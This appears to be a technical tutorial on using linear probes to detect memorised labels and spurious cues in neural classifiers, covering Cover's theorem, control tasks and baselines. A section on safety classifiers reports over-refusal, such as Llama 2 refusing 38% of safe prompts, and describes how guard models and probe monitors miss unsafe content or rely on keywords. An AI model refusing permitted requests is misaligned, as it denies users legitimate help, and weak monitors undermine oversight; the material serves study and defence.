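# Detecting memorised labels and spurious features in neural classifiers with linear probes

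## Background: linear probes, wrong labels and misleading cues

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit to the internal activations of a trained neural network to find out what information the network holds at a given point. The method comes from image recognition in the mid-2010s and has since spread to language models, where developers also use probes as safety filters. A network can score perfectly on its training set even if it has memorised wrong labels or relies on a surface property that usually goes with the right answer. Probes are useful for detecting both faults.

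### Layers, activations and the probe

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an answer through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a vector of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights learned in training, and outputs a new vector. A layer's activation, written *h*, is the vector it produces for one input. The readout is the network's final step, which turns its last activations into its output. In most classifiers the readout is linear. It computes one weighted sum per class and converts the sums into probabilities.

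A linear probe is the same kind of step, attached wherever the researcher likes. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, wrote it as

softmax(*Wh* + *b*)

If the activation has *d* numbers and there are *D* classes, *W* is a *D* × *d* matrix of weights and *b* is a list of *D* offsets. The weights and offsets give each class a score *z*. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp(*z*) for each class by the sum of exp(*z*) over all classes. With two classes, the formula reduces to a single direction in activation space, and the probe classifies an activation by which side of a boundary it falls on.

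Fitting the probe means choosing *W* and *b* so that the correct labels get high probability on a set of examples. The network's weights stay frozen during fitting, which is why Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers. The fitting problem is convex, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The researcher can choose any labels, so a network trained to recognise birds can be probed for birds or for the landscape behind them.

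### Memorised labels

Every training example has a given label, which a person or program assigned, and a true label, which is the correct one. If the two differ, the given label is corrupted (or noisy). Large datasets usually contain some corrupted labels.

Networks can easily fit wrong labels, as Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They took CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and gave every training picture a random label, so the pictures contained no information about their labels. They then trained ordinary networks with the usual settings. A small version of the Inception network, with about 1.65 million weights, reached 100% accuracy on the training set but only 9.78% on test pictures, which is no better than guessing. The same network trained on the true labels also reached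 100% on the training set, but scored 85.75% on the test pictures.

Training on random labels took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without having its settings adjusted for the task. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* examples with *d* numbers each. CIFAR10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each, so about 103,000 weights are enough, a small fraction of what the Inception network had.

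Memorisation means fitting an example's given label using details specific to that example, so that nothing learned carries over to new examples. Random labels isolate memorisation because a network can fit them no other way. When a photograph is correctly labelled "cat", we can't tell from the fit alone whether the network used features that cats share or a quirk of that photograph.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the range between the two extremes, where real datasets lie. They replaced each label, with probability *p*, by a class drawn at random. (One draw in ten picks the true class, so *p* = 0.5 makes about 45% of the labels wrong.) The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of *p*, while test error rose steadily towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The networks evidently learned the signal that remained and memorised the wrong labels.

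It is still unclear why networks with this much capacity generalise at all on true labels; *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) starts from the same experiment. The random-label runs, however, left out data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of each picture. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) restored augmentation and found that networks still fitted the random labels but kept useful features in their earlier layers, so memorising labels does not necessarily spoil every layer.

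### Cues that stand in for the concept

A classifier can also make mistakes when all its training labels are correct. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by combining photographs of birds and landscapes. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each type appear on their usual background, according to *Just Train Twice* (2021), and only 56 of the 4,795 pictures show a waterbird on land.

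The type of bird is the concept, the property that the classifier should detect. The background is a cue, because it correlates with the concept in the training data but does not define it. A cue becomes a spurious feature when a classifier relies on it, as a ResNet-50, a standard image network, did here. Its accuracy was 100% on the training pictures and 97.3% on test data with the same mix of backgrounds, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

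Accuracy by group shows that a cue harms a classifier's performance, and reliance measures how strongly the cue affects its output. Reliance is the change in output when the cue changes and the concept stays fixed. It can be measured as the average of *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*) over many examples, where *f*(*x*) is the probability that the classifier assigns to a class and *x′* is the same example with the cue removed. *UNMASK* (2026) applies this measure to language models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Many such models treat words shared by the two sentences as a sign that it does. When a program removed the overlap, the probability of "follows" fell by 15 percentage points on average. Keeping the concept fixed is difficult here, because removing words from a sentence can also change what follows from it.

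In AI safety, the usual worry is that a system meant to detect harmful intent will react to alarming vocabulary instead. A request to kill a person and a request to kill a Python process share a verb, but the second only asks how to stop a running program. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts with misleading wording like this and 200 unsafe prompts as contrasts. The safe prompts form a conflict set, meaning test examples in which the cue and the concept point to different answers. The unsafe prompts do not, because their wording and intent agree; they are included to catch a model that approves everything. A complete conflict set would also need harmful requests in mild language, which *XSTest* leaves out.

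Llama 2, Meta's 2023 chat model, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original system prompt. That model is long out of date, but the confusion persists in other systems. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes for harmfulness flagged between 29% and 42% of harmful-sounding but benign prompts from another test set. The probes used an untuned default threshold, so the exact rates deserve little weight.

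### Guard models and probe monitors

A safety classifier marks the prompts or responses of an AI system as safe or unsafe. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a set-up in which an application submits every pair of prompt and response to the classifier, then passes or blocks the pair according to the verdict. A wrong verdict either lets a violation through or blocks something harmless. The paper also points out that no agreed formal definition of safety exists, so in practice the deployed classifier's verdicts determine what counts as safe. Any cue the classifier follows therefore becomes an unstated part of the safety policy.

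A guard model is a separate language model fine-tuned on labelled examples. It makes its own full pass over the text of the conversation, which takes a lot of compute. One widely used guard, Llama-Guard-3-8B, has just over 8 billion parameters, according to *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025). Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard give their verdict as a word, which software takes from the probabilities of the next token (a word or piece of a word). Another guard, Beaver, outputs a single number that software compares with a threshold.

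A probe monitor is a probe applied to the activations of the model it monitors. The model already computes these activations to answer, so the only extra computation is running a very small classifier. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, work that informed monitors now running in Google's Gemini. The simplest version applies one linear probe to the activation at every token, averages the scores and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold. The design they selected adds nonlinear steps. It performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to give a verdict, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

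*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already found something similar for conversations in which a mistake could seriously hurt the user. Its probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on data unlike their training set, comparable to medium-sized language models doing the same job. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing.) A probe monitor takes little compute, but it depends on the internal geometry of one version of one model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) stresses, whereas a guard model works on text and can be used with any system.

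Both designs are vulnerable to misleading cues. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, found guard models that rely on keywords, and Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found a related weakness in both designs. Detectors that are supposed to compare a case with a written rule were just as accurate when the rule was deleted or replaced with another. This is expected for some of the guards, which never receive the rule. But one guard did receive it and usually cited the right clause, and its verdict still barely changed when that clause was replaced with a permissive one.

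Some developers try to reduce reliance on misleading cues by changing the training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard model trained on pairs of prompts that differ only in intent, keeping the same topic and, where possible, the same alarming words. A reliance measurement instead changes the cue and keeps the concept the same.

### Where each failure shows

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, classify the rules a network can learn by where they fail. Some rules fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source. This is overfitting, and it includes memorising labels. Other rules, which they call shortcuts, also work on new examples from the same source and fail only on data that differ systematically from the training set. Rules that rely on spurious features are shortcuts.

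Memorised labels and misleading cues differ in how many examples share the detail that the network relies on. With a memorised label, the network relies on a quirk of one example. New pictures lack that quirk, so the failure shows on ordinary held-out data, meaning examples from the same source that the network did not train on. Many examples share a misleading cue. Ducks and ponds occur together in the held-out pictures just as they do in the training pictures, so relying on the background helps there, and the failure appears only in pictures that have the cue without the concept or the concept without the cue. Such pictures can be very rare. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, and a classifier could get 40% of them wrong while losing less than half a percentage point of average accuracy on data with that mix.

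More held-out data with the same misleading cue will not reveal whether a network relies on it. In a toy task from Geirhos and colleagues, stars always appear in two corners of the image and moons in the other two. A rule based on either shape or position solves the training set and any test set with the same layout. Their network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes.

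*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports the most extreme figures. Probes were trained to identify handwritten digits from ten fixed image representations, and during training each digit always appeared with its own texture. Accuracy was 98.7% on held-out digits with matching textures. With conflicting textures it was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because the probes predicted the digit that had appeared with the texture in training.

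| Classifier | Training accuracy | Ordinary held-out accuracy | Accuracy where cue and concept part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, true labels (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% | 85.75% | – |
| Inception, random labels (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% | 9.78% | – |
| ResNet-50 on Waterbirds (Sagawa and colleagues) | 100% | 97.3% | 60.0% (worst group) |
| Probes on textured digits (*Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*) | – | 98.7% | 0.5% |

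An auditor therefore needs two tests to find both faults. Ordinary held-out data alone would lead the auditor to approve the Waterbirds network. The random-label network guesses on both matching and conflicting examples, so an auditor who only compared the two would see no difference.

The faults can also occur together. The Waterbirds network classified all of its training pictures correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, where the background was misleading. At least some of what it used to classify those 56 correctly did not work on new pictures of waterbirds on land.

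### What a probe adds to an accuracy figure

Accuracy describes outputs. A probe measures what information a layer makes linearly available, whether or not the output uses it.

A layer can contain information that a linear probe cannot extract. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between having information and being able to use it by printing the raw bytes of a photograph of a lion next to the photograph itself. The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the photograph would let a person recognise the lion in time to react. Similarly, a layer cannot add information about the input that the previous layer lacked, but it can rearrange that information so that a weighted sum can extract it. A linear probe measures how far this rearrangement has gone for one chosen property.

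*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes an experiment with images made of two stacked pictures, an easy digit on top as the cue and a harder picture below as the concept. When the cue matched the label perfectly in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst combination of cue and concept. Yet a linear classifier, fitted to the networks' last convolutional layer on images in which the cue no longer predicted the label, recovered the concept with high accuracy in two of the three versions of the task. It failed to do so in the version with the hardest lower pictures, cars and trucks. The same failure at the output can therefore have different causes inside the network, and retraining the last layer may be enough to fix it where the concept is available but is little use where it is not.

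Safety classifiers also encode information in their layers that their verdicts don't use. Sandoval and Topcu fitted probes to the internal states of Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and Beaver to predict when a verdict would conflict with a deployer's policy, then reversed the verdicts that the probes flagged. This caught between 29% and 81% of the unsafe content that the classifiers had let through, depending on the classifier and the dataset. A language model applying the policy judged which content was unsafe.

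## Fitting a probe whose score can be trusted

A probe is a trained classifier, so it can overfit. A probe that memorises labels is of little use to an auditor who wants to know whether the network has memorised them. A probe can also score well by using information that was already easy to extract from the raw input. Several choices affect the score, starting with where to attach the probe.

### Which layers to probe

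Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each of many layers and plot the error against depth. Alain and Bengio did this with a pretrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A probe on the input pixels misclassified 99% of held-out images, little better than guessing among 1,000 classes. The error was 94% after the first of the network's 16 blocks, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last. The error fell at almost every step, even though the network was trained for linear separability only at the final layer.

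A probe's accuracy across all layers is more useful than its accuracy at any one layer. In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) probed Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, for whether a prompt was positive or negative. The probe got all 48 held-out prompts right at almost every layer, including layer 0, the embedding, which is the vector the model looks up for each token. Leung then chose a label that depends on two words together, so that "not terrible" counts as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Accuracy now started at 50%, reaching 73% at layer 4 and 100% at layer 8. Someone who probed only layer 8 would have seen a perfect score in both experiments, although the network had to compute the answer only in the second.

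When probes are fitted to 27 layers, the best score is partly luck. Choosing the layer on one held-out set and reporting its score on another corrects for this. Computing time is a smaller problem. Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images a second through ResNet-50, but once they had saved the activations to disk, they could fit probes at 6,000 images a second.

### Pooling over positions and tokens

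Some layers are too large to probe whole. The first layers of Inception v3 produce a few million numbers per picture, and a single probe on them would need several gigabytes, more than the network itself. To reduce the number of inputs, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel (the map of one feature across the picture) over all positions for ResNet-50, and kept a fixed random selection of 1,000 numbers per layer for Inception v3.

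Neither method treats all layers equally. Keeping 1,000 values retains a quarter of a layer that has 4,000, but only about 0.2% of one that has 426,320. Averaging leaves 256 values per picture after ResNet-50's first block and 2,048 after its last, so the deepest probe has eight times as many inputs. This probably explains only a small part of the falling error, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, and it hardly changed at two of the three points where the width doubled.

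Averaging also discards most of the information about where something appears in the image, so a probe on averaged activations can miss a cue based on position.

For text, the researcher has to choose which tokens' activations to use. Leung averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Many researchers use only the last token, because in a model that processes text from left to right, only that token's activation can draw on the entire text. Averaging dilutes a property that appears at only one word, but the last token's activation may encode a prediction of the next token instead of the property. Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it in advance and applies it at every layer.

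### How many examples, and why training accuracy proves nothing

A linear probe with enough inputs can fit any labels at all, and a formula from the 1960s gives the point at which this stops. Take *N* activations of *d* numbers each and two classes. There are 2^*N* ways to label them. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, set out how many of these labellings a flat boundary through the origin can separate without error:

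*C*(*N*, *d*) = 2 × [ (*N*−1 choose 0) + (*N*−1 choose 1) + … + (*N*−1 choose *d*−1) ]

The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first *N* points yields one separable labelling of the larger set, or two if a separating boundary can pass through the new point, because shifting that boundary slightly puts the point on either side. Requiring the boundary to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so *C*(*N*, *d*−1) labellings yield two. Hence *C*(*N*+1, *d*) = *C*(*N*, *d*) + *C*(*N*, *d*−1), and repeating this step gives the sum.

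A probe also has an offset, so its boundary need not pass through the origin. The offset works like an extra input that always equals 1, which turns *d* into *d* + 1. The corners of a square have two coordinates, so *d* becomes 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. The two that a probe cannot fit put diagonally opposite corners in the same class and adjacent corners in different classes. Leung's negation label has this pattern, with the adjective varying along one side of the square and the negation along the other.

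Language models commonly have activations of 4,096 numbers, so *d* is 4,097 with the offset. When the number of points, *N*, is at most 4,097, the sum includes every term and equals 2^*N*, so a probe can fit any labelling of them. With 8,194 points, the sum covers exactly half the terms of a symmetrical row, so a random labelling is separable with probability one half. With 5% more points, that probability falls below one in 100,000.

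A probe's 100% accuracy on 4,000 training examples is therefore uninformative, because the probe would also have reached 100% on random labels. Such a fit also doesn't determine how the probe should classify a new example. Adding one example to a training set of 4,096 makes 4,097 points, and every labelling of 4,097 points is separable. Two boundaries can therefore fit all the training labels but put the new example in different classes.

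These figures are an upper limit for real activations, which tend to lie in fewer dimensions than they have components. General position usually fails for such data. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that the halfway point is then twice the number of dimensions the data span or, if the data fall into several pieces, twice the number for the piece that spans fewest. If activations with 4,096 components lay in a 500-dimensional subspace, a random labelling would become hard to fit after about 1,000 examples. But Cover's formula counts only perfect fits. A probe trained on rather more than 8,194 examples will miss some random labels and still fit far more than half, so training accuracy stays inflated well past the threshold and the probe has to be judged by its accuracy on held-out data.

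Alain and Bengio warn that a probe can overfit when a layer has too many features. To show what a classifier with enough weights can fit, they cite the finding by Zhang and colleagues that large networks can fit random labels, and they write that probe measurements would be "entirely meaningless" in that situation. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, misread this as a warning against probing networks that have memorised their labels. The two sentences they quote allow that reading, but the surrounding text is about the probe. Just before the quotation, Alain and Bengio say they want to avoid probes that overfit for this reason, and just after it they recommend reducing the number of features, which would not help if the network had already memorised its labels. Nothing in the passage rules out probing such a network, and Ketha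 and Ramaswamy went on to do it successfully.

### Regularisation and held-out data

When more examples are not to be had, the researcher can restrict the probe. The common way is to add a penalty to the fitting objective, so that the probe minimises

cross-entropy + *λ* × (sum of the squared weights)

Cross-entropy is the usual measure of how little probability the probe gives to the correct labels. A larger *λ* penalises large weights more, and a probe generally needs large weights to fit many individual quirks. Limiting the rank of the weight matrix also constrains the probe, by letting it use only, say, ten directions in activation space. A third method is to stop the fitting early, as Alain and Bengio did on handwritten digits, using 10,000 separate pictures to decide when.

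Each method has a setting to tune, and tuning it on the test data would bias the reported score. The researcher therefore needs three sets of examples: one to fit the probe, one to choose the layer and the penalty, and one to compute the reported score. If examples are scarce, the researcher can divide them into folds, fit the probe on all but one, score it on the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. In each round, they have to choose the penalty again without using the held-out fold.

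A probe's score also depends on how the examples are divided between training and testing. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes how a probe that labels single words may simply memorise that "walk" is a verb. Holding out sentences doesn't expose this, because new sentences consist mostly of words the probe has already seen, so the researcher has to hold out words. The same goes for anything that recurs across examples, such as near-identical photographs or prompts written from one template. Leung kept all the test adjectives out of the training prompts, but the probe still scored 100% at the embedding, because "glorious" already lies close to "wonderful" there. Holding out words prevents the probe from scoring well by memorising them, but a high score still doesn't show that the network computed anything.

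### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed using meaningless labels to measure how much of a held-out score comes from the probe's own capacity. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random, drawing common tags more often, and relabelled the whole corpus accordingly. If "dog" drew the tag for adverbs, it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help with this task, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

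| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The four probes are almost equally accurate on real tags, but they differ in how well they learn random ones. The probe with 1,000 hidden units was nearly as accurate on random tags as on real ones. Cutting it to ten units lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points on real tags and by 12 points on random ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and units during fitting, was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, but a rate of 40% lowered the 1,000-unit probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random tags.

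Two layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe for parts of speech scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is more accessible in the first layer and that the probe exploits it. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

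The random labels in a control task must follow a unit that appears in both training and test data and that the probe might be using as a shortcut. If every example gets its own random label, no probe can beat chance on held-out examples, so the comparison can't measure memorising. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position as the unit. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will let the model solve a task, and states from early in the reasoning succeed more often. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which measures how well the probe can tell positions apart. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so that position is as predictive as before and everything else is noise. The real probes' AUROC was higher than this second control's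 by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and the difference was positive for all 50 probes, so position alone can't account for their performance.

A single random labelling can give a misleading selectivity. Leung reports a selectivity of 0.73 at a layer where the real probe scored 100%, so the control probe must have scored about 27%, when guessing would give 50%. An unlucky shuffle had inflated the selectivity by more than 20 points. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) avoids this by repeating the shuffle ten times and averaging the results.

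A control task uses random labels to measure how much the probe memorises, whereas *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) uses them to measure how much the network itself memorises.

### Baselines: raw input, random weights, word counts

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. Even if they do, the network may not have learned to encode it during training. Hewitt and Liang also probed a version of ELMo in which the layers above the word embeddings were untrained, and the linear probe scored 96.3%, with a selectivity of 20.6. Other baselines are needed to measure what training contributed.

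The easiest baseline to run is the same probe on the raw input, which means pixels for an image network and token embeddings for a language model. If it does as well as the probe on a later layer, the property was already linearly available in the input. Leung's first experiment failed for this reason.

The next baseline is the same probe on the same network with random weights. In Alain and Bengio's test on a small network for handwritten digits, the probe's error before any training fell from 8% at the input to 2% in the later layers, and most of that drop came from the first step that sets negative numbers to zero. Random features can be useful because they spread the data over many new dimensions, where a flat boundary can separate the classes more easily. Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, proved that a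 single random layer, if it is wide enough, will with high probability make two sets linearly separable. Training should therefore be credited only with the improvement over the untrained network's score. Anagnostidis and colleagues used this baseline to judge what training on random labels had added to a network's features.

For text, a third baseline is a linear classifier that uses only word counts, which tests whether vocabulary alone predicts the label. On Leung's negation label, this classifier had to score at chance, and did, because each adjective and each negation appears equally often in both classes. The probe's rise to 100% by layer 8 therefore reflects something the network computed by combining words. Word counts have matched some safety probes, however, so a safety probe reported without this baseline might only be detecting keywords.

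### Should a probe be weak?

Researchers disagree about how much power a probe should have. Alain and Bengio preferred linear probes partly because adding layers makes the fitting problem non-convex. Results from powerful probes are also harder to interpret. A powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from any activations that preserve the input, in which case the probe, rather than the network, does the computation the task requires. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

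A stronger probe can be useful because a network may store a property in a form that no weighted sum can extract. Hewitt and Liang found signs of this when they trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. Probes with one and two hidden layers scored 92.3% and 93.9%, against 89.0% for the simplest probe (a bilinear one, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words). But the probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on the control task, higher than on the real one, so its advantage may come partly from real structure and partly from memorising. Selectivity can't show how much each contributes.

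Selectivity can mislead because a high score on a control task can come from the activations as well as from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model instead of fitting a separate classifier to its activations. The method scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real parts of speech, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison. Other evidence in the paper suggested the opposite. The paper attributes the contradiction to control tasks' assumption that activations can't help predict random labels. But activations contain the identity of each word, and a probe that can easily extract it needs little capacity to learn an arbitrary tag.

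Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed penalising a probe for its size instead of arguing about how large it should be. Suppose one person has the activations and their labels, a second has only the activations, and the first must send the second the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ *K* bits, where *K* is the number of classes. With a probe, a label it gave probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, which is 1 bit at *p* = 0.5 and close to 0 at *p* = 0.99.

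In the version that is easier to run, called the online code, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels at full price. Both people fit the same probe to those labels, and the sender uses it to encode the next block. They refit on everything sent so far and continue, roughly doubling the data each time until they reach the end. The total is

*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(next block of labels | probe fitted to all earlier blocks)

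where *t*₁ is the size of the first block. If the activations lay a property out simply, the probe picks it up from a few examples and most of the labels are cheap. Random tags stay expensive for much longer, since the probe has to see each word before it can know the tag. The other version, the variational code, charges directly for the information in the probe's weights.

Voita and Titov reran the part-of-speech experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. On ELMo's embeddings, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. The online code was longer for the random tags (302 kilobits) than for the real ones (173), as expected. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order for eight of ten probe designs on this layer, while ranking them by code length gave the right order for all ten. Code length also varied less between runs.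 With one random seed, accuracy was higher on the first layer than on the second (97.48% against 97.31%), and with another it was lower (97.38% against 97.48%), but the order by code length was always the same.

The method is still used, for instance in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025), but it doesn't replace the other controls. A code length of 192 kilobits means little unless we know that the same network with random weights needs 294, as Voita and Titov found for parts of speech on another corpus. The result also depends on the kind of probe that sender and receiver agree on.

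For these faults, a better reason to begin with a linear probe is that, on the last activations, it shows what a linear readout could have done with different weights. A nonlinear probe tests whether the information is there in any form. A researcher who needs to know that can add one, provided they report its control score beside it.

### Checklist

1. Fix the labels, the layers and the pooling rule before looking at any score.
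2. Compare the number of training examples with twice the number of inputs plus one (8,194 for activations of 4,096 numbers), and ignore training accuracy either way.
3. Split the data by whatever recurs (words, templates, sources), with separate sets for fitting, choosing and reporting.
4. Start with a linear probe and choose its penalty on the second of those sets.
5. Run a control task whose random labels follow the likeliest shortcut, and repeat it with several random labellings.
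6. Fit the same probe to the raw input and to the network with random weights, and for text add a word-count classifier.
7. Report the curve over all layers, with every baseline on the same plot.

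## Testing a network for memorised labels

A researcher can study what memorising does inside a network by planting wrong labels in the training set and training the network until it reproduces them. At each layer, they then fit one probe to the planted labels and another to the correct ones. Because they know which labels are wrong, they can score the probes separately on correctly and wrongly labelled examples.

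### The procedure

1. Take a dataset with labels you trust. For each training example, with probability *p*, replace the label with a class drawn at random from all *K* classes. Record which labels changed.
2. Train the network on the given labels until it reproduces nearly all of them.
3. Freeze the network and save every layer's activations for the training examples and for test examples with true labels. Do the same for the raw inputs and for a copy of the network with its initial random weights.
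4. Set aside part of the training examples. On the rest, fit one probe per layer to the given labels and another to the true labels.
5. Score both probes on the corrupted and the clean examples you set aside, and on the test examples. For corrupted examples, count matches with the given label and with the true label separately.

Step 1 changes a fraction *p*(1 − 1/*K*) of the labels on average, because some draws pick the class that the example already had. With ten classes, *p* = 0.8 makes 72% of the labels wrong and *p* = 1 makes 90% wrong. With two classes, even *p* = 1 leaves half of them correct. Papers usually quote *p*, so "80% corruption" usually means that fewer than 80% of the training labels were wrong.

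Step 2 takes some care because common training techniques, such as dropout and early stopping, keep a network from fitting wrong labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy left these out and trained each network until it reproduced at least 99% of its labels or had gone through the training set 500 times. Some networks still didn't reach 99%. At *p* = 0.8, an AlexNet (an older image network) reproduced only 88% of its labels on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, so it can't have memorised all the wrong ones.

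Step 4 sets examples aside because a probe can also memorise labels. Ketha and Ramaswamy built their true-label probes from the whole training set. For a fully connected network trained on CIFAR10 at *p* = 0.8, the best of these probes gave the correct class for 99% of the mislabelled training pictures but only about 48% of test pictures. The network was never given the true labels of those training pictures, so the gap comes from fitting the probe to those labels.

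A small verified set is enough to train the true-label probe, so the probe can be used outside experiments, where not all the true labels are known. *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?* (2020) fits a linear model to a layer's activations on a small clean set and uses the model's error on test data to measure how well the layer predicts the true labels. With few verified labels, the probe needs a strong penalty on its weights.

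### What the scores mean

A photograph of a cat may be labelled "ship" even though nothing in its pixels suggests a ship. A given-label probe fitted to other pictures can predict "ship" for it more often than by chance only if training has moved its activation towards those of other pictures labelled "ship". Frequent matches with corrupted labels are therefore direct evidence that memorisation has affected the layer's activations. If the layer still arranges pictures by what they show, the probe predicts "cat", which counts as an error against the given label.

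| Score at one layer | Memorised labels dominate | General features dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Given-label probe, corrupted examples | matches the given label | matches the true label |
| Given-label probe, clean training examples | high | high |
| True-label probe, corrupted examples | far lower than on clean ones | about the same as on clean ones |
| True-label probe, test examples | no better than before training | better than before training |

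The second row can't distinguish the two cases, because the given and true labels are the same on clean examples. It shows the given-label probe's score when the label is right, which is a baseline for its score on corrupted examples.

Both patterns can occur in one network. If early layers match the right-hand column and late layers match the left-hand column, the network has extracted features and then attached the wrong labels to them. A single layer can also show both patterns, since an activation with thousands of components can encode the class in some directions and the planted label in others. The given-label probe then reproduces corrupted labels, and the true-label probe still does well on test examples. If both probes do badly, the information may be missing or not linearly available.

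### Colour, texture and shape

Some of the earliest probes of memorising networks predicted measurements of the picture as well as its class. In *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019) trained Inception V3 on 5,640 texture photographs in 47 categories, once with true labels and once with entirely random ones. For each picture they computed 11 measures of colour, such as the share of blue pixels, and six of texture, such as contrast. They then used linear regression to predict each measure from a layer's activations and tracked *R*², the share of the measure's variation that the regression explains.

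For nine of the 17 measures, including green, blue and yellow, *R*² did not differ significantly between the two networks. For seven, including orange, red and contrast, it was markedly lower in the network with random labels. The share of white became easy to predict in both networks within 50 passes through the data. Memorising evidently did not erase these simple properties, although it made some of them harder to predict.

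The comparison with an untrained network is less convincing. On 376 held-out pictures, the mean squared error for the share of cyan pixels was 0.032 in the memorising network, 0.070 in the network trained on true labels and 200,000 in the untrained one. Graziani and colleagues interpret this as a drastic improvement through training. But a share lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. An error of 200,000 means that the regression broke down, so it is weak evidence of how much colour information random weights preserve. If the paper kept its measures on this 0-to-1 scale, the memorising network's error of 0.29 for orange is also worse than always guessing 0.5.

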